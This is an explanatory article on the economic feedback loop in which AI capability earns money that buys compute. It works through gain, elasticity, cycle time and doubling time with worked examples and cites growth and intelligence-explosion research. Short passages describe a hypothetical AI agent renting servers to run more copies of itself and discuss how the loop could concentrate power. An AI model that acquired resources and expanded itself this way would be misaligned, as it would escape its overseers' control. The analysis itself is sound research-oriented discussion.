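# Gain and cycle time in the loop from AI capability to money to compute

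## What is the loop from AI capability to money to compute and back?

The loop from AI capability to money to compute is a feedback process in which an AI system's abilities earn revenue, the revenue pays for computing power, and the extra computing power makes the system more capable or lets more copies of it run. The process can then repeat from a higher level. Economists know the general pattern as growth with reinvestment, as when a farmer sows part of each harvest. AI companies describe their business plans in terms of this loop. It also appears in models of economic growth and in arguments about how an AI system, or whoever owns it, could gain a great deal of power.

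### Once round the loop

A small firm whose AI system keeps the books for shops illustrates the loop. The system matches invoices to bank payments reliably enough for shopkeepers to trust it, and the firm turns this capability into money by charging a monthly fee. After paying its staff, electricity bill and taxes, the firm spends what remains on servers, which turns the money into compute (computing power). The compute then leads back to capability, because the firm can run more copies of the same system and take on shops it used to turn away, or train a better system that also does tax returns and commands a higher fee.

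Both routes can operate at once. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that doubling total compute lets a company run about twice as many copies and also train better ones, so revenue may more than double. This assumes customers still want the extra work at close to the old price. The essay acknowledges that competition and the falling usefulness of additional AI reduce this gain, but judges that neither has been strong enough so far to cancel it.

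OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains its own growth in the same terms. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), described a loop in which compute leads to better models, better models lead to wider use, wider use brings in revenue, and revenue buys more compute. She reported that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electric power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised recurring revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to over $20 billion in the same years.

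The two series rise together, as they would if the loop is at work, but also if investors paid for the compute and customers came afterwards. Friar's figures do not separate capacity bought with revenue from capacity bought with money from shareholders and lenders. OpenAI's later statement, *Building abundant intelligence*, says wider adoption supports "more investment", which could mean investment from either source.

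### What compute does

Nearly all the compute in this loop comes from specialised chips in data centres. AI developers use it for training, which produces a finished model, for experiments, which test ideas for the next model, and for inference, which means running a finished model. They run finished models to answer customers and to help with their own research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a public product. Across all AI chips, 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of use goes to inference and half to training.

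A server that does the books for a paying shop earns money this month, but a server that runs an experiment brings no money into the loop until the experiment has led to a better model and customers have paid for it. Many experiments never lead to a better model. Every developer has to choose how much present income to give up for future capability.

### Three settings

People use "the loop" to mean at least three different things, and wording that fits one can mislead when applied to another.

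For **an AI company**, the money is revenue, which it uses to buy or rent chips on the open market. Cunningham and colleagues note that a single firm can afford more chips as it grows without much effect on chip prices, and they think effects of this kind are clearly already happening. A company can also raise equity or debt to pay for compute before it has earned the revenue to cover it.

**An AI agent that pays for its own compute.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Such a system might take paid jobs and rent the servers it runs on. 80,000 Hours suggests that a chip might cost about $2 an hour to run and could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour if it did the work of a human knowledge worker. The essay applies this arithmetic to the AI industry at large, but it also fits a single agent. The figures assume that the AI can replace the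 worker and that the client keeps paying human rates. An agent with a handful of rented servers also couldn't train a leading model, so it would mostly use more compute to run more copies of itself or to run for longer.

For **a whole economy**, the money is total output, and more compute means more chips, factories and power stations. One company can get more chips by outbidding another, but the economy gets more only if somebody makes them. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimates in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that new chip factories take years to build, while training a leading model takes about three months. The loop may therefore be slow for the economy as a whole even when it is fast for one buyer.

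### The basic terms, with small numbers

Suppose the bookkeeping firm owns 100 servers and buys five more each month. The 100 servers are a *stock*, an amount that exists at a given moment, and the monthly purchases are a *flow*, an amount per unit of time. Flows add to stocks, and in this loop stocks also produce flows, since the servers bring in the monthly fees. Friar compares a stock, gigawatts, with a flow, yearly revenue.

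After six months the firm has bought 30 servers and scrapped 10 that wore out, so it has 120. If those six months were one full turn of the loop, from server to fee to new server in use, then the *cycle time* is six months. The *gain per cycle* is resources at the end of the turn divided by resources at the start, here 120 divided by 100, or 1.2. At that rate the firm needs nearly four turns to reach 200 servers, so its *doubling time* is about 23 months. If each turn took three months instead, the doubling time would be a little over 11 months. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the cycle time the "generation time", by analogy with populations and epidemics. He illustrates how it trades off against gain by noting that a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples its input in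 two.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. If ten percent more servers bring the firm about five percent more revenue, the elasticity of revenue to servers is 0.5, and if it stays at 0.5, the firm needs four times the servers to double its revenue. OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold in two years and its revenue about tenfold. Its models and products also changed over those years, so these figures mix the effect of compute with the effect of everything else and don't establish an elasticity of about one.

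The loop grows when its gain per cycle is above one, and its growth rate rises when its *loop elasticity* (the product of the elasticities at each step round the loop) is above one.

Growth is *exponential* when every doubling takes the same time, as when the firm goes from 100 servers to 200, 400 and 800 at equal intervals. Growth is *faster than exponential* when the growth rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In an extreme case that Ord takes from earlier writers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and each later one half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date like this is *singular*, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow such a curve all the way. Growth can be faster than exponential without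 being singular. A quantity that squares every year, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, eventually overtakes any exponential but is still finite at every date.

Capability is harder to measure than servers or dollars because it has no natural unit. The research group Epoch AI tries to provide one with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number that is higher for models that do better on harder tests. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150, so the size of a point is a convention.

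Conventions like this can change the apparent shape of growth. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with strength defined by the odds of winning, so the same improvement is exponential when measured in strength. Anyone who claims that AI capability is growing exponentially, or faster, should therefore state the unit.

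### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the idea, that machines could design better machines, doesn't involve money. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

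Cunningham and colleagues dispute the word "unquestionably". Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the work may stall for lack of something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as chips for experiments. In either case, machines could keep designing better machines while progress slowed.

Two decades after Good, Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put hardware and a budget into the argument. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, machines included, with the human community of the day as 1. He let *x* stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* for yearly spending on machines. Two equations connect them:

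dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. In the second, a bigger community brings down the cost of computing more quickly. Solomonoff set the constant *A* so that a community of size 1 would halve the cost every four years, which was roughly the trend he saw. In this model, *c* reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget. If *R* is 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price, the date is 4.62 years away. With a hundredth of that budget, it is 21.51 years away. The wait is less than five times as long because the growth comes mostly from falling computing costs. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down at some point before *c* reaches it.

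His *R* is a constant, though, which leaves out the link from capability to money. Someone outside the system pays *R* every year, and the machines' work never raises it, however capable they become.

Later writers came closer to filling that gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, recast Good's argument as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment". Forethought distinguished a software loop, where AI improves the algorithms behind the next AI, from loops in which AI improves chip designs or builds more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include money explicitly. In their loop, capability raises output, and output finances compute and data, which in turn raise capability. The loop can describe a company, if output means revenue, or a country, if output means gross domestic product. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their main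 numerical estimate, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to turn more slowly than the software loop.

### Why the loop matters for arguments about power

Many arguments about AI and power begin with a system that is extremely good at one thing, such as writing software. That skill does not by itself give the system influence over factories or governments. The usual way to gain such influence is through money, which buys things the skill cannot produce. Among these purchases, compute is the one that adds to the system's own abilities. The loop continues only if the skill sells for enough to buy compute that then brings in more than it cost.

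Many valuable technologies never set off a self-sustaining cycle of investment and growth. 80,000 Hours gives the example of electric light, which mattered enormously but did not lead people to buy ever more lamps. AI could also fail to set off such a cycle if its strengths stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which systems rapidly get better at optimising algorithms but hardly improve at the work that the rest of the economy pays for. Such a system might be remarkable in a laboratory but earn too little to expand much beyond it.

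If the loop closes but turns slowly, the company that owns it still grows, but everyone else has time to respond. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival and both grow at the same rate. If their resources double every year, the leader has about 1.4 times as much as the rival. If they double every two months, the same six-month lead gives it eight times as much. Ord makes this point about self-reinforcing AI research, where a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

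The doubling time also affects how far safeguards lag behind. If a regulator takes a year to study a system and write rules for it, the developer's resources will by then be twice as large with yearly doubling, or 64 times as large with doubling every two months.

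## What does a gain above one mean?

Resources grow when the gain per cycle is above one. Depending on the loop elasticity, that growth may slow with each cycle, hold steady or speed up, so resources don't necessarily double at regular intervals.

Writers on AI often treat the two thresholds as one. In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what leading AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some commentators speak of "recursive self-improvement" whenever a model's capabilities help to improve models. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Evidence that models help to improve models doesn't show that the feedback is that strong.

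Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, imagine an economy in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. The economy reinvests a tenth of its output, 2 units, so inputs grow by 1 percent. Once inputs have doubled to 400, the economy must reinvest 4 units to keep growing by 1 percent, which requires 40 units of output. If output has reached 50, inputs grow by 1.25 percent, and if it has reached only 30, they grow by 0.75 percent. The gain is above one in both cases, but growth has sped up in the first and slowed in the second.

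The human population is a historical example of growth that sped up. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 140 years from 800 million, and 40 years from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways of farming it, so food output more than doubled when the population did.

### A worked example

A constructed example shows both thresholds at work. Let *R* be the resources in the loop at the start of a turn, and suppose that each turn uses them up and produces new ones, as a farmer uses up seed corn:

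R(next) = k × R^e

The exponent *e* is the loop elasticity, meaning that one percent more resources at the start of a turn gives *e* percent more at the end. The constant *k* combines all the other factors, such as the price of a server, the profit margin and the reinvestment share.

| k | e | Resources, turn by turn | Gain per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1, 4, 8, 11.3, 13.5 | 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 |
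| 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1, 2, 4.6, 12.5, 41 | 2, 2.3, 2.7, 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5, 1.46, 1.42, 1.37, 1.32 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 2, 2.07, 2.15, 2.26, 2.39 | 1.03, 1.04, 1.05, 1.06 |

The loop in the first row has the highest opening gain in the table, but it is the only growing loop that levels off. Its resources approach 16, because 4 times the square root of 16 is 16. Resources that start above 16 fall toward the same level. From 100, they drop to 40, then 25, and eventually settle at 16.

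In every row, each turn's gain equals the previous turn's gain raised to the power *e*. With *e* at 0.5, each gain is the square root of the one before, so the gain moves towards one and growth dies away. With *e* at 1, the gain never changes. With *e* above 1, a gain above one rises each turn and a gain below one falls, so an elasticity above one speeds up growth only in a loop that is already growing, and speeds up the loss in a loop that is losing resources.

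All this holds *k* fixed. Suppose instead that cheaper chips, fresh money from investors or something else outside the loop raises *k* by 10 percent every turn. The loop with an elasticity of 0.5, which stopped at 16 when *k* was fixed, then settles into growth of 21 percent a turn for as long as *k* keeps rising this way. A long record of exponential growth is therefore compatible with a loop elasticity well below one. This is why Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with outside inputs held constant. They note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady technical progress has needed an ever larger research effort.

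### Minimum size

The last two rows of the table have the same *k* and *e* and differ only in where they start. The dividing line between growth and decline is 1.69, the level at which the gain is exactly one. The loop that starts at 2 grows to 4.7 after ten turns and about 1,000 after twenty. The loop that starts at 1.5 shrinks to 0.8 after ten turns and less than 0.02 after twenty. With increasing returns, a loop can therefore have a minimum starting size, below which it shrinks toward zero instead of growing without limit.

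Fixed costs are a common cause of this pattern. Suppose each of the bookkeeping firm's servers earns $10 a day after its own costs, and the firm pays $500 a day for an office and an engineer however many servers it runs. With 100 servers it has $500 a day left to reinvest, and with 110 it has $600. So 10 percent more servers leave 20 percent more to reinvest, an elasticity of 2. With only 40 servers, the firm would lose $100 a day.

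As the firm grows, though, the fixed cost matters less. At 1,000 servers, adding ten percent more raises the surplus by only about 10.5 percent, so the elasticity has fallen to about 1.05. A small firm or a lone AI agent could therefore measure an elasticity well above one in its early months just because of its fixed cost, and it would be wrong to expect the same figure later.

### When old capital survives

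Servers are not seed corn. A server that earned money this month will usually still be there next month, so new purchases add to the old stock. If nothing ever wears out, and purchases arrive continuously, the stock *X* follows

dX/dt = k·X^e

The right-hand side is always positive, so the stock keeps growing and never levels off. With *k* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the loop that stopped at 16 now passes through 1, 9, 25, 49 and 81 at equal intervals. Its growth rate still falls, and each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth of this kind as "fizzling out". In a model without wear, the phrase means that growth falls further and further behind an exponential, though the stock continues to rise.

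The minimum size also disappears. With *k* at 0.9 and *e* at 1.2, a stock of 1 was too small to last in the table, but here it grows and reaches infinity after about 5.6 units of time. The table's loops stay finite at every turn, even when *e* is above one. This difference comes from the length of a turn.

Real equipment lies between the two extremes. If a fraction *d* of the stock wears out per unit of time, the equation becomes

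dX/dt = k·X^e − d·X

When *e* is below one, the stock again settles at a finite level, where purchases just replace what wears out. With *k* at 4, *e* at 0.5 and *d* at 1, that level is 16, as in the table. With *d* at 0.25, which means equipment lasts four times as long, the level is 256. When *e* is exactly one, the stock grows at the constant rate *k* minus *d* if *k* is larger than *d*.

When *e* is above one, there is again a minimum size the loop must exceed to grow. With *k* at 0.9, *e* at 1.2 and *d* at 1, that size is 1.69, and halving *d* lowers it to 0.05. Longer-lived equipment can therefore allow growth in a loop that would otherwise be too small. Equipment life doesn't affect whether growth speeds up, because a large stock loses the same percentage to wear as a small one.

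In this equation, a loop that starts above the minimum keeps growing, but that isn't true of every loop. In his Forethought paper, Ord states the general requirement as a positivity condition, meaning that net additions must be above zero at every level from the starting point upwards. A loop could overcome its early losses and still stop growing at some later size, for instance if it needed more customers than it could reach.

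### Several loops at once

In practice, the single number *e* used so far has to be worked out from the separate links in a loop, and AI developers have several loops running at once. Cunningham and colleagues give rules for combining them.

The elasticities along a loop multiply, so a strong link can make up for a weak one. For example, links of 0.5 and 2 give a product of 1. But if any link is zero, the product is zero however strong the others are. This happens, for example, when better algorithms improve only a capability that nobody pays for.

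When loops share one accumulating stock, their elasticities add. The basic model in the paper has one such stock, algorithmic efficiency, which affects further improvements through two loops. In one, efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. In the other, the existing stock affects new discoveries directly, since past ideas can help researchers find new ones or leave them only the harder ones. Suppose the direct loop has an elasticity of 0.3. Suppose also that one percent more efficiency raises capability by 1.6 percent, and one percent more capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 percent, so the loop through capability has an elasticity of 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. One percent more efficiency acts through both loops at the same time, and both affect the same flow of improvements, so the total elasticity is 1.1, which exceeds one even though neither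 loop's elasticity does.

Addition no longer works when two or more stocks, such as algorithms and chips, grow at different rates and feed each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for this case, using a growth model in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. The test starts with a feedback matrix, a table with a row and a column for each stock. Each entry is the percentage by which additions to the row's stock rise when the column's stock rises by one percent.

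Take a constructed case with two stocks, algorithms and chips:

| | 1% more algorithms | 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to algorithms | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Additions to chips | +0.6% | +0.5% |

If both stocks rise by one percent, additions to each rise by 0.5 plus 0.6, or 1.1 percent. Additions rise by more than the stocks, so the growth rate goes up. The 1.1 is the matrix's *dominant eigenvalue*, the factor by which the matrix multiplies a mix of percentage changes while keeping their proportions the same. Growth speeds up when this eigenvalue is above one. In a less symmetrical table, the mix that keeps its proportions would not be one percent of each, but the same rule would apply.

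If both cross-links weaken from 0.6 to 0.4, the eigenvalue falls to 0.9, so growth slows down. Algorithms have their own loop with a gain of 0.5, chips have one with a gain of 0.5, and the loop that runs through both has a gain of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Adding these gains gives 1.16, which would wrongly suggest that growth accelerates.

For two stocks, Cunningham and colleagues use a shortcut. They measure how far each stock's own loops fall short of one, and growth speeds up if the product of the cross-links is larger than the product of these two gaps. Here both gaps are 0.5, so their product is 0.25. If both cross-links are 0.6, their product is 0.36 and growth speeds up. If both are 0.4, their product is 0.16 and it doesn't.

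Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill do add across different stocks (software, chip technology and chip production), but they add a different quantity, *r*, which is the number of times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. Unlike the raw elasticities above, *r* already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Adding values of *r* gives the right answer if every stock raises the same shared pool of research labour, so that a gain in any of them helps all the others equally.

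### The condition with money included

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue test to a model with five stocks: algorithmic efficiency (A), training compute (T), data (D), compute for experiments (E) and inference compute used for research (K). Capability (C) depends on the first three. Output (Y) depends on capability and pays for more compute and data. Write ε(Y,C) for the elasticity of output with respect to capability, and so on for other pairs, and write Ȧ for the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. Their condition (4) for self-sustaining acceleration is then

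ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]

\+ ε(Y,C) · [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]

\+ ε(C,A) · ε(Y,C) · [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]

\> 1

Each of the three terms is the further percentage rise in capability that a one percent rise produces through one route.

The first term is the software loop. Its divisor corrects for the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. If past discoveries make new ones easier and ε(Ȧ,A) is 0.5, the divisor is 0.5 and the term doubles. If each discovery makes the next one harder and ε(Ȧ,A) is −1, the divisor is 2 and the term halves.

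The second term describes the indirect economic loops, in which more capable systems earn more money, the earnings buy training compute and data, and these raise capability. The term does not include algorithms, so these loops can operate even if nobody finds a better way to train a model.

**The direct economic loops.** In the third term, the earnings fund research by paying for experiments and for AI systems that work as researchers. Both speed up the improvement of algorithms, which raises capability. The same divisor applies because this route, like the core loop, passes through algorithmic efficiency.

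The terms can add up to more than one even when each is below 0.5, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ε(Ȧ,A) is −1, ε(Ȧ,C) is 0.8 and ε(C,A) is 1. The core loop is then 0.4. Suppose also that ε(Y,C) is 0.5. If the elasticities of capability to training compute and data are 0.6 and 0.2, the indirect loops add 0.4. If the elasticities of algorithmic improvement to experiments and research inference are 0.6 and 0.4, the direct loops add 0.25. The total is 1.05, just over the threshold.

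The link from capability to output appears in two of the three terms. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the total drops to 0.92. If it falls to zero, only the core loop's 0.4 remains. In this example the software loop is far too weak to speed itself up, so a total above one depends on whether better AI brings in enough extra money.

The choice of capability scale does not affect the total. If we squared every capability score, every elasticity that leads into capability would double and every elasticity that leads out of it would halve. Each term contains as many links into capability as out of it, so the products stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about the core loop, and it holds for the money terms too. We can therefore apply the condition without settling what a point on a capability index is worth, as long as every link uses the same index.

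Condition (4) also assumes, among other things, that finance responds one for one to output, so that when output rises by one percent, purchases of training compute, data, experimental compute and research inference each rise by one percent. That is reasonable for a firm that reinvests a constant share of revenue and buys at constant prices. If the firm's own purchases push up chip prices, so that ten percent more revenue buys only eight percent more chips and data, both economic terms shrink by a fifth, and the total in the example falls from 1.05 to 0.92.

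Outside finance could push the response the other way. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations and only partly on current revenue. They suggest that Y could instead be read as the whole budget, so that ε(Y,C) measures how much extra money a more capable model brings in from customers or fundraising. A company could then pass the test even if its sales barely responded to capability, for as long as investors stayed willing to fund it.

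The condition also assumes that neither the algorithmic self-loop nor the indirect economic loop is self-sustaining alone, so ε(Ȧ,A) and the whole second term are each below one. If ε(Ȧ,A) were above one, algorithmic progress would speed up by itself, but the divisor would turn negative and the formula would give a meaningless result. If the second term alone were above one, the total would also be above one, and the condition would still correctly predict that growth speeds up. The speedup would then come through purchases of compute and data, with or without better algorithms.

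Condition (4) tests whether the growth rate rises with the level. It doesn't account for wear or the loop's starting size, so a loop can pass it while its gain per cycle is below one. The loop that shrank from 1.5 in the first table, for example, had an elasticity of 1.2. A company or an agent that has to replace old hardware out of its earnings can therefore pass condition (4) and still not earn enough to cover its costs.

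The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the core loop below the threshold. It leaves out the two money terms, and METR's note describes it as a very loose first draft.

### What a measured elasticity can show

Suppose researchers measured the loop's total elasticity as 1.14. If it stayed at that value forever, the equation dX/dt = k·X^e would give singular growth. Ord objects that no such measurement can show whether growth is singular.

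His argument concerns the time needed to climb from the present level to infinity. This is the sum of the times spent at each level, and growth is singular only if that sum is finite. Any range that researchers can measure adds a finite amount, so whether the whole sum is finite depends on the levels above that range, which nobody has observed.

One of Ord's examples is growth in which dA/dt = A ln A. Its elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which is about 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. The elasticity stays above one as A grows, so growth keeps speeding up, but A is finite at every date. A researcher who measured the elasticity only at A = 1,000 could not distinguish this process from one with a constant elasticity of 1.14, which reaches infinity in finite time.

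A measured elasticity below one doesn't rule out singular growth either, because the elasticity can rise as A grows. Suppose dA/dt = √A + 10⁻⁶A². When A is 100, the second term is negligible and the measured elasticity is about 0.5. Above 10,000, the second term is larger than the first, the elasticity climbs towards 2, and A goes to infinity in finite time.

Elasticities can change for ordinary reasons. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps whose computing costs add up, where AI improves only one step. If the steps start out equally expensive, eliminating the cost of the improved step would only halve the total. As that step improves, its contribution to the loop elasticity falls towards zero, and the result is a temporary "growth spurt".

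Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives another reason, which applies to research. Past data come from a time when researchers were scarce and one more could usually find useful work. Automation could increase the number of researchers far faster than methods for dividing work among them improve. He argues that no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, past estimates remain a good guide. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later, or automation raises the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

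Trammell does think a low historical estimate would be informative. In his model, if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, automated research on fixed inputs will not explode. This goes further than Ord allows, because it assumes a particular form for the equations, and Ord argues that the data do not determine that form.

Ord counts a reading above one as limited evidence for singular growth and a reading below one as limited evidence against it. He would also use evidence on how the elasticity has been changing and how far the cycle time can fall. Repeated readings would help in the first example above, where the elasticity falls from 1.14 to 1.07 as A rises a thousandfold, but only if they were precise enough to detect the fall. Current measures of AI capability are probably too noisy for that near the threshold.

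For many practical purposes, we don't need to know whether growth would lead to a singularity. A local elasticity shows whether the growth rate is currently rising or falling, with outside inputs held fixed, and that may be enough. In the worked example with *k* at 2, ten turns multiply resources about a thousandfold when *e* is 1. When *e* is 1.2, they multiply resources about 65 millionfold, even if the elasticity falls below one on the eleventh turn.

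## How does the length of a cycle set the doubling time?

A loop with a gain of 2 might double its resources every week or every ten years, depending on how long a turn takes. Suppose a loop starts with resources R and multiplies them by the same gain G in every turn of length T. After a time t it has completed t/T turns and holds R × G^(t/T). Resources have doubled when G^(t/T) reaches 2, and solving for t gives the doubling time D:

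D = T × ln 2 / ln G

A hypothetical loop with a gain of 1.1 and a cycle of one month doubles its resources in 0.693/0.0953, or 7.3 months. Another with a gain of 2 and a cycle of one year takes 12 months. The first loop grows faster even though it adds only 10 percent per cycle, because it completes twelve cycles in a year and multiplies its resources by 3.1, while the second only doubles them.

Halving the cycle time T always halves the doubling time D. The effect of raising the gain G depends on where G starts, because D depends on the logarithm of G. Raising G from 1.05 to 1.1 cuts the doubling time from 14.2 cycles to 7.3, which is nearly as good as halving the cycle time, but raising it from 10 to 20 cuts the doubling time only from 0.30 cycles to 0.23. A firm that barely breaks even on each cycle can benefit a lot from small savings, while a firm whose cycles already pay back many times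 over does better to shorten them.

The formula can also be used to calculate the gain a loop would need to produce an observed doubling time. On Friar's figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 7.4 months. Suppose OpenAI had paid for all of that growth out of earnings, at constant prices. If a dollar took three months to go round the loop, each turn would have needed a gain of 1.3. A one-year cycle would have needed a gain of 3.1, and a two-year cycle 9.5. Few investments return nine times their cost in two years, so if the cycle is that long, most of the money must have come from investors and lenders.

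### Earnings that arrive over years

The formula assumes that a turn pays everything back at its end. A server earns a little every day for years, and its owner can reinvest the first month's earnings long before the server wears out. Population biologists have the same problem, since a mother has children at different ages and her eldest daughter may have children before the mother has her last. They solve it with the Euler–Lotka equation, which gives a population's growth rate from the ages at which its members reproduce.

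To apply it to servers, suppose that each dollar spent earns nothing for L years, while the firm builds and installs the equipment. It then returns m dollars a year for reinvestment, over a working life of N years. The firm's spending today comes from all the servers now at work, which it paid for between L and L + N years ago. If spending grows at a steady rate r, the firm spent less in the past, by a factor of e^(−ra) for purchases made a years ago. Adding up the earnings from all those purchases and dividing by today's spending gives

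1 = m × e^(−rL) × (1 − e^(−rN)) / r

The factor e^(−rL) discounts earnings for the delay, and the last factor adds up the earnings over the working life, with later earnings counting for less. We can find the r that balances the equation by trial and error, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r.

Suppose m is 0.6 and N is 5. Each dollar returns three dollars over the life of the hardware, so the total gain is 3 regardless of the delay.

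| Building delay | Growth rate r | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 76% | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.35 | 42% | 2.0 years |
| 2 years | 0.26 | 30% | 2.7 years |

A two-year delay more than doubles the doubling time, even though the firm earns the same amount from every server. The simple formula would understate this effect. With no delay, the average dollar of earnings arrives 2.5 years after the purchase, so the formula uses a T of 2.5 years and a G of 3, which gives a doubling time of 1.6 years. The true figure is 1.2 years, because the firm reinvests the early earnings before the later ones arrive.

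Extending the life of hardware shortens the doubling time less than building it faster does. With a one-year delay, using servers that last ten years instead of five raises the total gain from 3 to 6, but shortens the doubling time only from 2.0 years to about 1.75. Keeping the five-year servers and removing the delay shortens it to 1.2 years. The extra earnings from longer-lived servers start six years after the purchase, when the firm has already grown more than tenfold, so they add little to its growth.

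In this equation a delay can slow growth but can't turn it into decline, because the rate r stays above zero as long as m × N is above one. Interest changes this, because a firm that borrows at 10 percent to fund a two-year build owes 21 percent more by the time the servers start bringing in revenue.

### Two loops that feed one pool

A dollar can also come back by more than one route. Suppose the bookkeeping firm rents its servers, and each dollar of rent brings in 60 cents of reinvestable fees after three months. The same work also produces records that the firm uses to train a better system, and the higher fees for that system bring in another 90 cents two years after the original spending. These numbers are invented. Neither loop would grow alone, since one has a gain of 0.6 and the other a gain of 0.9. Both return money to the same pool, though, so each dollar brings back $1.50 in total.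 The growth rate solves

1 = 0.6 × e^(−0.25r) + 0.9 × e^(−2r)

which gives an r of 0.35 and a doubling time of 2.0 years.

If the firm halves the two-year cycle to one year, the doubling time drops to 1.1 years. If it halves the three-month cycle instead, the doubling time drops only to 1.9 years. At steady growth, about 55 cents of every dollar the firm spends comes from recent fees and 45 cents from the better system. With the short cycle halved, the 55 cents arrive about six weeks sooner, whereas with the long cycle halved, the 45 cents arrive a year sooner.

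Timing only the quickest loop would therefore give the wrong pace. An AI system that rewrites its own tools overnight has a cycle of hours, but if that loop's gain is well below one, growth still depends on slower loops. The length of the fast cycle matters more once that loop can grow on its own. If the three-month cycle has a gain of 1.1 instead of 0.6, the pool doubles every 0.73 years. Halving the short cycle then cuts the doubling time to 0.53 years, about the same as halving the long one, which cuts it to 0.50.

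### How long real steps take

Ord's rough estimates of the delays in AI research loops range from seconds to decades. Designing a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Forethought's estimates of three months for a training run and years for a chip factory fall between these extremes. Its researchers expect delays to be shortest in the software loop, longer in the chip-technology loop, and longest in the chip-production loop.

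These are order-of-magnitude figures, precise enough to rank the loops but too coarse to use in the Euler–Lotka equation with any confidence. They also cover only research and manufacturing, while the resource loop has commercial steps as well. Customers have to try the system, trust it and sign a contract, and then the developer has to order chips, find or build a data centre and get electricity to it. The time each step takes depends on suppliers, sites and queues that differ from project to project.

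Some of these waits run side by side, so adding them up would overstate the delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that chips take 6 months to arrive, a building takes 18 months and a power connection takes 30 months, and that the company starts all three on the same day. If filling the finished servers with paying work takes another 3 months, the first revenue arrives after 33 months, which is the wait for power plus those 3 months. With the same returns as before (an m of 0.6 for five years), resources double every 3.2 years. Instant chip delivery would not change this, because the chips would sit in a warehouse until the power was connected. Cutting the power connection to 12 months would reduce the doubling time to 2.5 years, and the building would then be the longest wait.

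A company that rents servers in an existing data centre skips most of the wait, as long as the data centre has spare capacity. The timing of payment also matters. If the buyer pays on delivery, the months before delivery don't tie up its cash. An ordinary firm's cash cycle likewise starts when it pays its suppliers and ends when it collects from its customers.

### When the cycle gets shorter as it turns

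In all these examples the cycle time stays fixed while resources grow. Better AI might also shorten the cycle, for example by designing the next model faster. Toby Ord examines this case in an August 2026 paper for Forethought and concludes that whether growth can be singular depends on the cycle time.

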